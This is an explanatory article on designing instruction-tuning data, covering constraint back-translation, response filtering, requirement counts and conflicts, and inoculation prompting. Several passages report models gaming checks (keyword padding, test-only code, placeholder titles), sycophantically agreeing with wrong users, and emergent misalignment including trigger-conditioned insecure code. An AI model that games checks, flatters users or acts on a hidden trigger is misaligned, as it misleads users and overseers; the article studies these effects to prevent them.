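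Qi and colleagues used back-translation to build a dataset called CRAB. They started with 4,500 pairs from four existing datasets, including Evol-Instruct, and kept only responses longer than 300 words so that each would happen to meet a variety of requirements. Llama 3 70B proposed requirements and then rechecked each one against the response. Scripts handled six countable types of requirement, such as length, keywords and punctuation. They then combined requirements at random, usually six to eight per example, to make 13,500 examples with an average of 7.1 requirements each.

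A model can recognise that a response has three paragraphs more easily than it can write three paragraphs to order, so this method is less demanding. It can still add requirements that the response doesn't meet. In one sample from the paper, someone asks for an easy sequence of moves for a speed-solving cube. One added requirement is that every word in the response must have at least 15 characters, which almost no English text could satisfy. Another version of the question asks for ten moves or fewer, apparently because that is the count given in the response, but the sequence has 13.

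The researchers reviewed 50 examples and found little noise. But their scripts generated a requirement about characters per word for 21% of the examples, so a faulty script could have affected many of them.

Some of the other requirements describe the response accurately but are nearly useless. The cube response must be "in English" and have an informative and helpful tone, but a chatbot would do that anyway. It must also include the phrase "complicated finger tricks", which a script copied from the response and no user would think to ask for. A long list of requirements can therefore rule out very little that matters.

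### What training on CRAB achieved

The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on CRAB together with ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. For 70% of the training on CRAB, they reversed the task, giving the model an instruction and its response and training it to predict the requirements. The table compares the result with Conifer and with variants of the method. The IFEval figure averages the benchmark's four accuracies, and the FollowBench figure is the hard satisfaction rate.

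| Training of Mistral 7B | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|
| CRAB, with both directions | 54.5 | 43.3 |
| CRAB, reversed task only | 53.9 | 42.1 |
| CRAB, normal task only | 52.1 | 42.6 |
| Instruction and requirements both generated from the response | 52.7 | 39.7 |
| Conifer, published result | 53.9 | 44.9 |
| Conifer, retrained on the same version of Mistral | 53.3 | 45.0 |

CRAB and Conifer are practically tied. CRAB's lead is smaller than the sampling error, which is about two points for a score near 50% on a benchmark as small as IFEval. Generating the instruction and the requirements together did worse, especially on FollowBench. Qi and colleagues suggest that writing both at once is harder than adding requirements to an existing instruction.

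The second row is the most surprising because that model scored within a point of the full method on IFEval without ever practising answering CRAB's detailed instructions. Its only ordinary training came from ShareGPT. If the gains came mainly from seeing responses obey stated requirements, leaving out that practice should have lowered the score more. Learning to name the requirements a response meets may be a good way to learn what they mean, which is why the researchers tried it.

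CRAB's clearest weakness was on FollowBench's style requirements, such as writing like Shakespeare, where its model did much worse than Conifer's. Back-translation can only state requirements that some existing response meets, and ordinary chatbot answers rarely sound like Shakespeare. Adding the requirement before the response is written works better for style, because the model then has to write something unusual. CRAB's model did better than Conifer's on the items that mix several kinds of requirement.

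### Whether requirements make responses worse

Qi and colleagues also suspected that requirements lower the quality of the text. They took 100 instructions from IFEval and FollowBench and had Llama 3 70B answer each with and without its requirements. GPT-4o then rated how engaging, understandable, fluent and coherent the responses were. It gave full marks less often to those written under requirements. One such response contained placeholders such as "[database name]" and lacked detail.

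This is some evidence for back-translation, but the ratings don't show whether a response scored low because it was badly written or because it followed its instructions. A user who asks for a very short answer in capital letters will get a less engaging one, and may be happy with it. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) uses a better-controlled design. It extracts requirements from a model's successful answers and measures whether stating them interferes with solving the task. The model has already produced a correct answer that meets those requirements, so they can't make the task impossible.

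After both models had further preference training, a judge preferred the CRAB model to the Conifer model 60.6% of the time, corrected for length, which is consistent with the ratings. The datasets also differ in their topics and sources, so the way their responses were produced may not explain the result.

### The comparison that CRAB leaves out

The CRAB study has no condition that trains on the same pairs with their original short instructions, so we can't tell how much the added requirements helped. Mistral trained on ShareGPT alone scored 46.3 on IFEval in earlier work, well below CRAB's 54.5. But CRAB also added thousands of long, carefully selected responses, which might have helped with any instructions.

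Guo and colleagues later fine-tuned two models on several datasets with the same set-up. The table shows how many IFEval prompts the models passed under loose scoring.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| CRAB | 42.1% | 44.6% |
| Evol-Instruct | 42.7% | 45.3% |
| Conifer | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| ShareGPT | 46.4% | 47.1% |
| Tülu 3 Persona IF | 73.9% | 73.9% |
| RECAST | 76.3% | 73.4% |

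CRAB, Conifer and Evol-Instruct all did worse than ordinary conversations from ShareGPT. The test presumably left out CRAB's reversed task, which may have put CRAB at a disadvantage. Tülu 3 Persona IF did far better than any of them, probably because its instructions state the kinds of requirement that IFEval checks, including keywords, formatting, length and capital letters.

Guo and colleagues built RECAST from Tülu 3 Persona IF by identifying requirements that the original responses met and adding them to the instructions. They then had several models write new responses and chose the best by vote. This gives up the main advantage of back-translation, because the new responses may not meet requirements that were taken from the old ones. RECAST's examples have 13.4 requirements on average. On the hardest test prompts, which had at least 15, no leading model met every requirement more than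 13.5% of the time, so many of RECAST's responses probably break at least one. Training on them still raised FollowBench scores by 1.7 points for Llama and 2.7 for Qwen. On IFEval, Llama gained 2.4 points and Qwen lost 0.6. These effects are small, and the comparison is between detailed instructions and even more detailed ones.

Chay-intr, Harnchang and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation*, came closer to the missing comparison. They derived rules from existing translations, had a model retranslate the same text under those rules, and kept the translations that followed them. They then trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on nearly two million of these translations and another on the same data with the rules deleted from the instructions. After correction for length, the model trained with the rules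 won 62.6% of comparisons on plain translation and 59.5% on translation with rules, where 50% would be a tie.

For at least one narrow task, this experiment shows what the prompt studies couldn't, which is whether more specific instructions in the training data make a better model, because it changed the instructions and kept the responses the same. Surprisingly, the rules helped just as much when the test prompt contained none. The model trained without the rules may have learned them as defaults. If some training translations avoid contractions because of a rule that the model can't see, the model will sometimes avoid them when nobody has asked. Chay-intr and colleagues think instead that the rules helped the model match the style of good translations in general. The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit for an ordinary dataset, because deleting the rules hid the reasons for the translator's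 deliberate choices.

### Checking responses before training

Whichever procedure a builder uses, it makes sense to check every stated requirement and keep only the responses that pass. The simplest method is to choose requirements that a script can check. According to the *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), TeleChat2's developers had a model add up to about six such requirements to an instruction and write a response, then used scripts to discard the responses that failed.

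For other requirements, a model can turn each one into a yes-or-no question and judge the response against that checklist. Chay-intr and colleagues did this, and 56.5% of their translations passed every question. A model can also write a small program to check each requirement. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* does this and keeps a program only if it gets at least five of six test cases right. This threshold is lenient, because if five programs were each right five times in six, and their errors were independent, all five verdicts would be right only 40% of the time.

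Checking responses with both programs and judges seems to work best. In *VerIF* (2025), which used reinforcement learning rather than supervised fine-tuning, removing either kind of check made the trained model worse. Using programs alone worked especially badly, probably because about 78% of the requirements needed judgement.

A response can also pass every check and be useless. *LIFT* (2026) describes a Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning with a reward that checked only form. The model began to answer with little more than the required words, and later with empty headings and endless repetition. These problems didn't appear with a similar set of prompts when the reward also covered content. Filtering an instruction dataset does less to encourage responses that exploit the checks, because the model that writes the responses doesn't learn from the results. But the checklist still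 needs an item on whether the response does the task.

Skipping the filter may do little harm if most responses are already good. When Chay-intr and colleagues left it out, the full method's win rate against the unfiltered version was only about one point above a tie, well within the margin of error. Only 56.5% of the unfiltered translations followed all their rules, but those that passed had 3.7 rules on average, which implies that the model obeyed something like 86% of the individual rules. Stating a rule therefore still made the matching behaviour much more likely. None of these studies trained a model on data in which most stated requirements were broken, so the claim that such data is worse than vague instructions rests on the training objective, not on an experiment.

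Passing a filter doesn't guarantee good training data either. In *ImproveAnyTask* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents repeatedly retrained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to raise its IFEval score. The score fell from 74.7% after they switched to a narrower dataset, about two thirds of it program-checked examples. It later rose to 85.2% after they trained the model on checked answers that came with reasoning about each requirement. This was a single run in which most steps built on earlier ones, so it doesn't show which change helped.

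Filtering can also skew a dataset toward instructions with few requirements. In Pyatkin and colleagues' results, a filter would have kept mostly prompts with one requirement and almost none with five. The models also tended to succeed and fail on the same prompts, so adding a second or third model would have kept few more of the hard ones. A builder should therefore count the requirements before and after filtering, and collect more attempts at the prompts that rarely pass. If a response breaks one requirement out of five, the builder can instead delete that requirement from the instruction and keep the response. The pair then matches, but a builder who always does this will end up with a dataset with no difficult requirements.

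## How many requirements to state and how varied they should be

Anyone building an instruction-tuning dataset has to decide how many requirements to put in each instruction and how many different kinds to use across the dataset. Much of the evidence comes from IFBench, which Pyatkin and colleagues built to test whether models had learned to follow requirements in general or only the 25 types in IFEval.

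### A test with unfamiliar requirements

IFBench has 300 prompts, most of which combine a request from a real chatbot conversation with one or two requirements drawn from 58 new types. Some types are ordinary, such as setting a minimum and maximum number of words. Others are odd, such as requiring the response to contain two statements for every question, or forbidding consecutive words with the same first letter. Annotators checked that each requirement suited its request.

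In 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored over 80% on IFEval, while leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's requirements. Overfitting probably explains part of the gap, but they also deliberately chose difficult requirements for IFBench. Even a model that had never seen either benchmark would presumably find it harder to include ten palindromes than to avoid commas.

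Scores have since risen unevenly. In November 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3 led the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* with 83.3%. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, reported in May that GPT-5.5 scored 75.9% and that three leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.7, was near the top of Artificial Analysis' general ranking and scored 89.1% on IFEval in *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026). Following unfamiliar requirements is therefore still a partly separate skill, which a generally strong model can lack.

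### What the training experiments varied

Pyatkin and colleagues also wrote 29 new types of requirement for training, none of which appear in IFBench. They added these types and IFEval's to requests from an existing instruction-tuning dataset, then trained models with reinforcement learning. Each model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, a program checked them, and training made the better-scoring responses more likely. A response earned credit for each requirement it met, so it could be useful for training even if it broke others.

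One experiment varied the maximum number of requirements per instruction from one to six. Allowing up to five or six worked better than allowing up to three, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three and IFBench's at most two. Each instruction had between one requirement and the chosen maximum, so the datasets with higher maximums still included short lists. Longer lists also give the model more practice with each type of requirement for the same number of prompts, and the gain may come from that practice rather than from having to satisfy several requirements together.

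To test variety, Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on all 29 new types of requirement plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's. Scores on IFEval were highest with all 25. The number of IFEval types had much less effect on IFBench scores, which suggests that training on a benchmark's own requirements mainly helps with that benchmark. They still found that a larger and more varied set of types helped models generalise.

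The range of numbers in the requirements also affected IFEval scores. If the limits in the test prompts run from "at most 1 sentence" to "at most 20 sentences", the training data can use the same range, a wider one, or a separate one such as 20 to 40. Training on a separate range consistently gave lower scores, while a wider range did about as well as the test's own range and often better. A model trained only on the higher limits apparently doesn't fully learn what "at most" means.

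The researchers also removed whole categories of requirements from training. Leaving out length or keywords lowered IFEval scores the most, while leaving out letter case or format barely changed them. The model had less to learn about format, since before this training it already met 94.2% of IFEval's format requirements and 82.9% of those about case, compared with 68.6% for length. Another model may still need formatting requirements, so the builder of a dataset should first check how well their own model already follows them.

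Requirements can also vary in where they appear. In some prompts, the user first gets an ordinary answer and then asks the model to rewrite it under a new requirement. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on single-turn prompts scored 45.9 on single-turn IFBench and 71.7 on the rewriting version. Training on a mixture of both kinds of prompt raised these scores to 54.8 and 72.9, although single-turn IFEval fell from 89.1 to 86.6. Training only on rewriting lowered both IFBench scores.

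*VerIF* used training data with five broader categories of requirement (length, keywords, format, content and style) and an average of 6.2 requirements per instruction. After reinforcement learning, a model improved on most of IFEval's categories, including some outside those five, though it gained more on the ones it had practised. Its score on a test of following system messages rose from 33.2 to 54.7, and it improved on conversations in several languages, even though all the training data consisted of single-turn prompts in English. Training on five broad categories can evidently produce wide improvement, but "style" alone covers many possible requests, so this number isn't comparable with the 29 narrow types above.

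### What carries over to supervised fine-tuning

All these experiments used reinforcement learning, and supervised fine-tuning does not produce gains of the same size. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on the same instructions. Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's IFEval score from 72.6% to 83.7%. Fine-tuning the model on its own accepted responses, drawn from 64 samples per instruction, gave a score of 72.1%. Only 40% of the instructions produced any correct responses, so most of the hard ones were missing from the fine-tuning data. Ren and colleagues' supervised baseline also barely raised the same model's score, from 73.9 to 74.2.

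Supervised fine-tuning did much better in the RECAST comparison, where examples with IFEval-like requirements worked far better than ordinary conversations. It probably did better there because stronger models wrote the responses in those examples, so the model being trained could learn from answers it couldn't yet produce.

The lessons about variety probably carry over, because they concern which situations the training data covers. There is some direct support for this in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), where varying the instructions during supervised fine-tuning greatly improved performance on unseen versions of the instructions in two puzzle tasks. A model trained with one fixed prompt can memorise what to do without interpreting the instruction.

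The advice to use up to six requirements is harder to transfer to supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning can use a response that meets four of six requirements, because the program gives it a lower score than one that meets all six. Supervised fine-tuning treats every response in the dataset as correct, so a builder who wants six requirements has to find a response that meets all six. This quickly becomes difficult as requirements are added, judging by the pass rates of strong models.

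### The cost of training on form alone

Pyatkin and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model went through instruction tuning and preference training before the reinforcement learning. The table shows how its scores changed. The third row adds a reward model, which rates how well the response answers the request.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
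| Rewarded for meeting requirements | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Reward model added | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The model became better at obeying requirements and worse at open-ended chat. Suppose someone asks for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. A usable recipe has to repeat words like "the" and "cream", so it fails the check. A string of 40 different words about coffee and sponge passes, even if nobody could cook from it. The checking program rewards only the second response, and after thousands of such cases the model has learned to prioritize the requirement over the task.

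In one extreme case, the model had to solve a pricing problem for a flower shop while using certain keywords, highlighting at least six sections and writing at least 972 words. It kept repeating the keywords in bold and never attempted the problem.

Someone who really wants a recipe without repeated words has to accept a worse recipe. But AlpacaEval consists mostly of ordinary requests, so the drop of 12 points suggests that the neglect of content had spread to prompts that gave no reason for it. Adding the reward model recovered most of the AlpacaEval score but gave up most of the gain on IFBench. (That run was also shorter than a typical one, at 1,100 steps against about 2,000, so it may not show the best available compromise.)

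As a stricter remedy, Guo, Liang and colleagues had a language model judge whether each response did what the user actually wanted, and gave no reward if it didn't. They measured cheating with prompts that invited shortcuts. For example, when asked for a blog title in double angle brackets, a cheating model returns just the word "title" inside the brackets. The check reduced the rate of cheating from 14.5% to 7.6%. Without it, the model cheated more but scored higher on IFEval, at 90.0% compared with 83.7% for the full method.

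Chat quality does not always fall, however. In *VerIF*, one model's AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, though a second model's slipped from 16.6 to 15.5. Most of the study's requirements concerned meaning and needed a judge, which may have protected the content. But the model that improved had only been through instruction tuning and was weak at chat, so it had more room to improve than the model in the table.

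In an instruction dataset, it is safest to avoid pairing a requirement with a task it would ruin. For example, a ban on repeated words suits a slogan better than a recipe.

### Long lists at the time of use

Even if training on up to six requirements helps, stating everything the writer wants in a prompt can make a model less likely to meet each requirement. Yang and colleagues tested this with the requirements they had collected. When a prompt stated one requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time on average. When it stated 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. If GPT-4o's successes were independent, it would meet all 19 requirements in only about 5% of responses.

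The losses were larger for some requirements than for others. GPT-4o became 81.3% less likely to use analogies and examples, and Llama became 63.9% less likely to mention transport options. Neither requirement obviously conflicted with the rest of its list. Yang and colleagues think the models simply neglect some items as the list grows.

Later studies show the same decline, but it begins at different points. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), the strongest of 15 models fell below 50% success at seven simultaneous requirements, and 12 of the models did so at three or fewer. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), models had to include 10 to 500 keywords, and the strongest models' performance held steady for a while before declining sharply. The kind of requirement probably explains much of the difference. A model can satisfy a keyword requirement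 by inserting the word once, but it has to follow a rule about structure throughout the response. In the 15-model study, each added structural requirement lowered performance twice as much as an added requirement about words.

These results are consistent with Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment, because training on several requirements can make a model better at handling one or two, while a longer prompt only gives the same model more to do. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) finds that the models that follow individual instructions best also do best on lists, so training that improves how a model follows single instructions should also help it follow lists.

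A training dataset can therefore include instructions with five or six requirements even if users will rarely write them, but someone writing a prompt for a finished model should leave out what the model already does. Yang and colleagues tested this by having a program search for the best subset of 19 requirements to state. The program dropped about half of them, which shortened the prompts by more than 40% and raised average accuracy on all the requirements, stated or not, by 3.8%. It was most likely to drop formatting requirements, which models often meet without being told.

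*Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that a single requirement about the form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%.

### Requirements that conflict

Requirements combined at random are sometimes impossible to satisfy together. For example, one of Pyatkin and colleagues' training requirements forbids repeating any word, and another requires using a keyword several times. They kept such combinations out of the training data with a dictionary that lists which types of requirement conflict.

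A dictionary of pairs is quick to apply but misses some conflicts. Consider these three requirements:

- write exactly three sentences
- use fewer than ten words in each sentence
- write at least 50 words

Requirements can be compatible in pairs but impossible to meet together. For example, a response can meet any two of these requirements, but not all three: exactly three sentences, at most nine words per sentence, and more than 27 words in total. A script that checks for conflicts therefore has to compare the numbers in the requirements as well as their types.

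Another risk is that a language model asked to add requirements will force a suggestion from its prompt onto an unsuitable task. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) describes a dataset whose builders chose a set of compatible requirement types in advance and told the model that the listed requirements were only suggestions.

Ren and colleagues measured how their system, SEIF, performs without its filter for conflicting instructions. In SEIF, one copy of a model writes increasingly hard instructions, and a second copy is trained with reinforcement learning to follow them. A third copy acts as the filter and rejects conflicting or invalid instructions. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. CFBench is another test of instructions with several requirements.

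| Version | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9 | 47.0 | 55.1 |
| SEIF | 78.6 | 51.0 | 59.0 |
| SEIF without the filter | 75.4 | 45.0 | 54.9 |

Removing the filter lowered the model's score by 3.2 points on IFEval and 6.0 on CFBench, leaving it worse on CFBench than before training. This probably overstates the danger for an ordinary dataset, because SEIF rewards the copy that writes instructions whenever the other copy fails, and an impossible instruction guarantees failure. Unfiltered training therefore encourages contradictions that random combination would produce only by accident. The filter agreed with human judgments only about 80% of the time, so even a rough check can be worth having.

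Another way to find impossible instructions is to test them on a model. Guo, Liang and colleagues argue that the number of requirements is a poor measure of difficulty, since one hard requirement can be harder to meet than five easy ones. They had a model attempt each instruction several times. If it passed too often, they added requirements, and if it passed too rarely, they started again. Removing this selection by difficulty lowered the final IFEval score from 83.7% to 79.1%.

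The same test adds almost no work in supervised fine-tuning, where the builder has to collect and check responses anyway. No response to a contradictory instruction can pass an accurate check, so the builder removes the example. Without the check, the example would stay in the dataset with a response that violates a requirement.

### Complexity or length?

In *Tree-Instruct*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested whether more complex instructions make better data for supervised fine-tuning. They took 1,000 examples from a version of Alpaca and had GPT-4 add 3, 6 or 10 nouns or verbs to each instruction, then write a new response. For example, "Implementing effective strategies to curb environmental pollutants in the atmosphere" became a request that also covered factories, vehicles, monitoring equipment and enforcement.

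They trained Llama 2 on each version and measured how often GPT-4 preferred its answers on AlpacaEval to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Training data | Total tokens | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 original examples | 186,000 | 46.0% |
| 4,000 original examples | 757,000 | 55.9% |
| 1,000 examples, 3 additions | 386,000 | 59.5% |
| 1,000 examples, 6 additions | 547,000 | 66.4% |
| 1,000 examples, 10 additions | 609,000 | 72.7% |

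The second row controls for the amount of text. Training on four times as many simple examples, which contained more tokens than the most complex set, gave a score 16.8 points lower, so the gain did not come just from training on more text.

But the control doesn't rule out answer length as the cause. The average example, instruction and response together, grew from 186 tokens to 607, while the 4,000 simple examples stayed short. GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher, and these win rates aren't corrected for that. A model trained on long responses could win more often without learning anything from the complexity of the instructions.

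The experiments on training order fit this explanation. Training on the easiest version first and the hardest last gave a win rate of 71.0%, compared with 65.1% in the reverse order. A model that finishes training on the longest responses would presumably write longer answers. The study also measured general quality rather than whether responses met their requirements. It gives little reason to add details for their own sake, since a request that mentions factories and vehicles may not constrain the answer any more than the original does.

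### A plan for one batch

Suppose a builder is preparing 1,000 examples for a model that will summarise local news for residents. No experiment has established the best proportions for such a batch, so the numbers below are only a reasonable starting point.

The builder first lists 25 types of requirement that matter to these users, starting with the gaps found in the manual check. They might cover length, format, the intended reader, and what to include or omit. Several should be conditional, such as "If the article gives a deadline, put it first", since models are bad at guessing those. The builder keeps two or three further types out of the batch for later testing.

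For requirements that include a number, such as a word limit, the dataset builder picks a range wider than users will need. If most users will ask for 50 to 150 words, the limits in the dataset can run from 20 to 300.

Of the 1,000 instructions, 200 state no extra requirement, because many users will just ask for a summary and the model needs a good default. The other 800 state one to six requirements each, for a total of 2,200, or 88 of each type. The table shows how many instructions would get an acceptable response if the model writing the responses met each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others and of its earlier attempts.

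| Requirements stated | Instructions | Pass on first attempt | Pass within four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 180 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 162 | 200 |
| 3 | 160 | 117 | 159 |
| 4 | 120 | 79 | 118 |
| 5 | 80 | 47 | 78 |
| 6 | 40 | 21 | 38 |
| Total | 800 | 606 | 793 |

Before the builder generates responses, a script removes known conflicts between requirements and checks the arithmetic, and the builder reads 50 instructions to see whether a person might plausibly send them. An instruction with four requirements could be "Summarise this article for people who live near the bridge, in two or three sentences and under 60 words. If it gives a reopening date, start with that."

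The model then writes up to four responses to each instruction. Scripts check the length and format, while a judge checks the remaining requirements and whether the response is a good summary. About seven instructions should fail all four attempts by chance. The actual number will be higher because some requirements are much harder than others. But if 80 instructions fail, the builder should look for conflicting requirements or a faulty script before running more attempts.

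Deleting requirements can produce extra examples from the successful responses, but a deletion is safe only if the behaviour it leaves behind would make a good default. *Enhancing Complex Instruction Following for Large Language Models with Mixture-of-Contexts Fine-tuning* (2025) points out that if requirements are independent, any subset of them still gives a valid example. A response that meets six requirements also meets any three of them. But it still shows the effects of the other three, which the model may learn as defaults, like the hidden rules in the translation experiment.

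## When responses show behaviour their instructions never asked for

Suppose the model that writes responses for the local-news dataset tends to end its summaries with an opinion, such as "This is great news for the town," although none of the instructions mentions opinions. The responses may pass every check on length and format, but training makes whatever they share more probable, so a model trained on them will end its summaries with opinions too.

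The obvious remedy is to delete those sentences. Other faults are harder to remove because they are mixed up with the content the builder wants. For example, well-documented programs may be insecure, and persuasive arguments may be rude. Two groups of researchers proposed changing the instructions instead. The builder adds a request for the fault, called an inoculation prompt, to each training instruction, such as "End with your own opinion", and leaves it out when people use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on small open models in *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, worked mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

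Like constraint back-translation, inoculation makes the instruction fit the response. The difference is that the builder hopes nobody will ever make the added request.

### Why asking for a fault can keep it out of the default

Suppose that, before training, a model ends 5% of its summaries with an opinion when it isn't instructed to. If a training response ends with one, that choice adds 4.3 bits of loss, and training reduces the loss by making opinions more likely. When the instruction is to include an opinion, the model may already do so 80% of the time. The same choice then adds only 0.3 bits, so training changes the model little.

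Wichers and colleagues sketch this as a formula. Let $d$ be how often the model shows the behaviour under an ordinary prompt, $r$ how often the training responses show it, and $e$ how often the untrained model shows it under the inoculation prompt. If training brings the model's behaviour under the inoculation prompt exactly to $r$, then

$$d_{\text{after}} = d_{\text{before}} + k\,(r - e)$$

$k$ is the share of that change carried over to ordinary prompts. Suppose 90% of the training responses contain an opinion and $k$ is 1. Ordinary training would raise the default from 5% to 90%. With the instruction "End with your own opinion", which elicits opinions 80% of the time, the default would rise only to 15%. A vaguer instruction, such as "Write in a lively style", might elicit opinions 20% of the time, and the default would then rise to 75%.

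The formula also applies to behaviour the builder wants, so an inoculation prompt can block that too. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on responses that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model still picked up nearly all the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. But when the responses were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness suppressed both traits. The model's playful answers already tended to be empathetic, so it had little empathy left to learn. In these experiments $k$ was consistently close to 1.

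If $k$ is well below 1, the default stays low for a different reason. The model has learned the behaviour, but as something to do under the inoculation prompt.

An experiment by Tan and colleagues supports the idea that an inoculation prompt works through what the model already expects. They first taught a Qwen model to speak German when its system prompt was "You are Alice" and Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it further on German responses. When this second stage used a standard helpful-assistant prompt, the model began to speak German as Bob too, but when it used "You are Alice", the model kept speaking Spanish as Bob. When the researchers skipped the first stage, "You are Alice" gave no such protection, because the name had no connection with German.

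### Four kinds of unwanted behaviour

Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation on four datasets. The table's last column shows how closely a prompt's success was related to how strongly it had elicited the behaviour before training.

| Training responses | Unwanted behaviour | Example of an inoculation prompt | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | passing only the visible test | "Your code should only work on the provided test case" | 0.57 |
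| Scores for restaurant reviews | using ambiance as a cue | "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews" | 0.90 |
| Answers to maths questions | agreeing with wrong users | "Behave as if the above solution is correct" | 0.57 |
| Replies on Reddit | toxicity | "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post" | 0.69 |

In the coding dataset, every solution returned the value that the visible test expected. The researchers counted a new solution as correct if it also passed two hidden tests. All four inoculation prompts did better than ordinary training followed by a safety instruction at the time of use. With two of them, a Qwen model solved more problems than it had before training, although none of its training examples contained a general solution. The model had presumably learned syntax and the answer format from the faulty programs.

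The restaurant dataset contained a false cue. Reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and the others scored 0, 1 or 2. The test set reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on the cue would do badly. The best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the cue.

The maths dataset shows that responses can be fine individually and still teach a model a fault. In each example, a user correctly proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the response praised the user, confirmed the answer and worked it out. A model trained on these examples learned to agree with users even when they were wrong, because nothing in the data distinguished agreeing from checking. Most prompts that presented the user's solution as correct reduced this habit, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the task.

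For the Reddit dataset, the researchers selected replies that were both persuasive and toxic. Four of the five inoculation prompts lowered the trained model's harassment score compared with ordinary training and a safety instruction. Its replies also became slightly more persuasive, perhaps because the language model that scored them gave politer arguments higher marks.

### How much the wording matters

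In the restaurant experiment, prompts worked better when they identified exactly which reviews had higher scores. Each review came with a list of categories, such as "food, service". Mentioning "ambiance in the Review categories" worked better than "reviews about ambiance", probably because it pointed to text in the model's input. Prompts that named an irrelevant category, such as shoe size, did much worse. More detail did not always help, since stating the exact scores for each group worked slightly less well than saying only that one group scored higher.

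Some differences between wordings are hard to explain. In the maths experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective, even though both wordings seem to ask for the same thing. On Reddit, "very mean and disrespectful" worked better than "harassing", while a request for a reply that would trigger a moderation system did not work at all.

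Inoculation can also target the wrong part of a response. When the maths prompts asked for praise, the trained model gave less praise to users who were wrong but still agreed with them. Unrelated instructions, such as "Answer in English", had little effect in any of these experiments, so changing the training prompt is not enough by itself.

The correlations in the table suggest that a quick way to choose a prompt is to try several on the untrained model and keep the one that elicits the fault most often. I would use this test more to discard bad candidates than to pick the best one, because the correlations include neutral and unrelated instructions and so partly reflect the easy distinction between relevant and irrelevant prompts. In the maths experiment, every prompt that failed to elicit extra agreement also failed as an inoculation, but three that elicited a lot of it worked poorly too.

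The coding experiment raises a bigger problem for the proposed mechanism. The 0.57 comes from Mixtral, a model that had already been instruction-tuned. The Qwen model had not, and none of the inoculation prompts made it cheat before training, yet they still worked. Without elicitation, the formula allows protection only if $k$ is below 1, which means the model learned to tie the cheating to the prompt during training. Inoculation can apparently work either through elicitation before training or through a link learned during it, and the two have different consequences when someone later uses a similar prompt.

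### Inoculating with a system prompt

Tan and colleagues put their inoculation prompts in the system message. In one test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths answers written in capitalised Spanish. They trained one copy with the prompt "You always respond in Spanish", so that it would learn only the capitals. When they later changed the prompt to "You are a helpful assistant. Be concise", 75% of its answers were in capitalised English, which appeared nowhere in its training responses. Without "Be concise", only 35% were. A second copy, inoculated against capitals, answered in lower-case Spanish 96% of the time with "Be concise" and 100% without it. Inoculation therefore separated the two habits, but how well the model kept the wanted one depended on which habit it was and on an apparently minor change to the prompt.

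Tan and colleagues then studied emergent misalignment, an effect discovered in 2025. Models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, may also start to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. To measure this, they asked eight open-ended questions, drew 100 answers to each and repeated the training three times. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data greatly reduced the misaligned answers on three datasets, one of which contained nothing harmful, only odd tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

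However, the inoculated models still wrote insecure code. The prompt described a malicious character and mainly kept that character from spreading to other tasks. A developer who wants secure code would need a prompt that describes the security holes, or better training responses.

For the insecure-code dataset, a general inoculation prompt about malice and a specific one about subtle errors in code both reduced misalignment. A placebo with nearly the same wording as the specific prompt, but no mention of errors, did not. Another test used 6,000 insecure programs with a secret trigger phrase in the user's message and 6,000 secure programs without it. Here "You are a malicious, evil assistant" was much less effective than a prompt that limited the malice to messages with "an unusual token". When bad behaviour in the data depends on a condition, the inoculation prompt seems to need to state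 that condition.

The paper that first reported emergent misalignment had already included an even simpler comparison. It kept the insecure programs the same but had users explicitly request them, for instance for a computer security class. Models trained on this version showed almost no misalignment on the standard questions. Changing only the instructions had changed what the models learned from identical responses, including how they behaved on questions unrelated to code.

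### The behaviour can return

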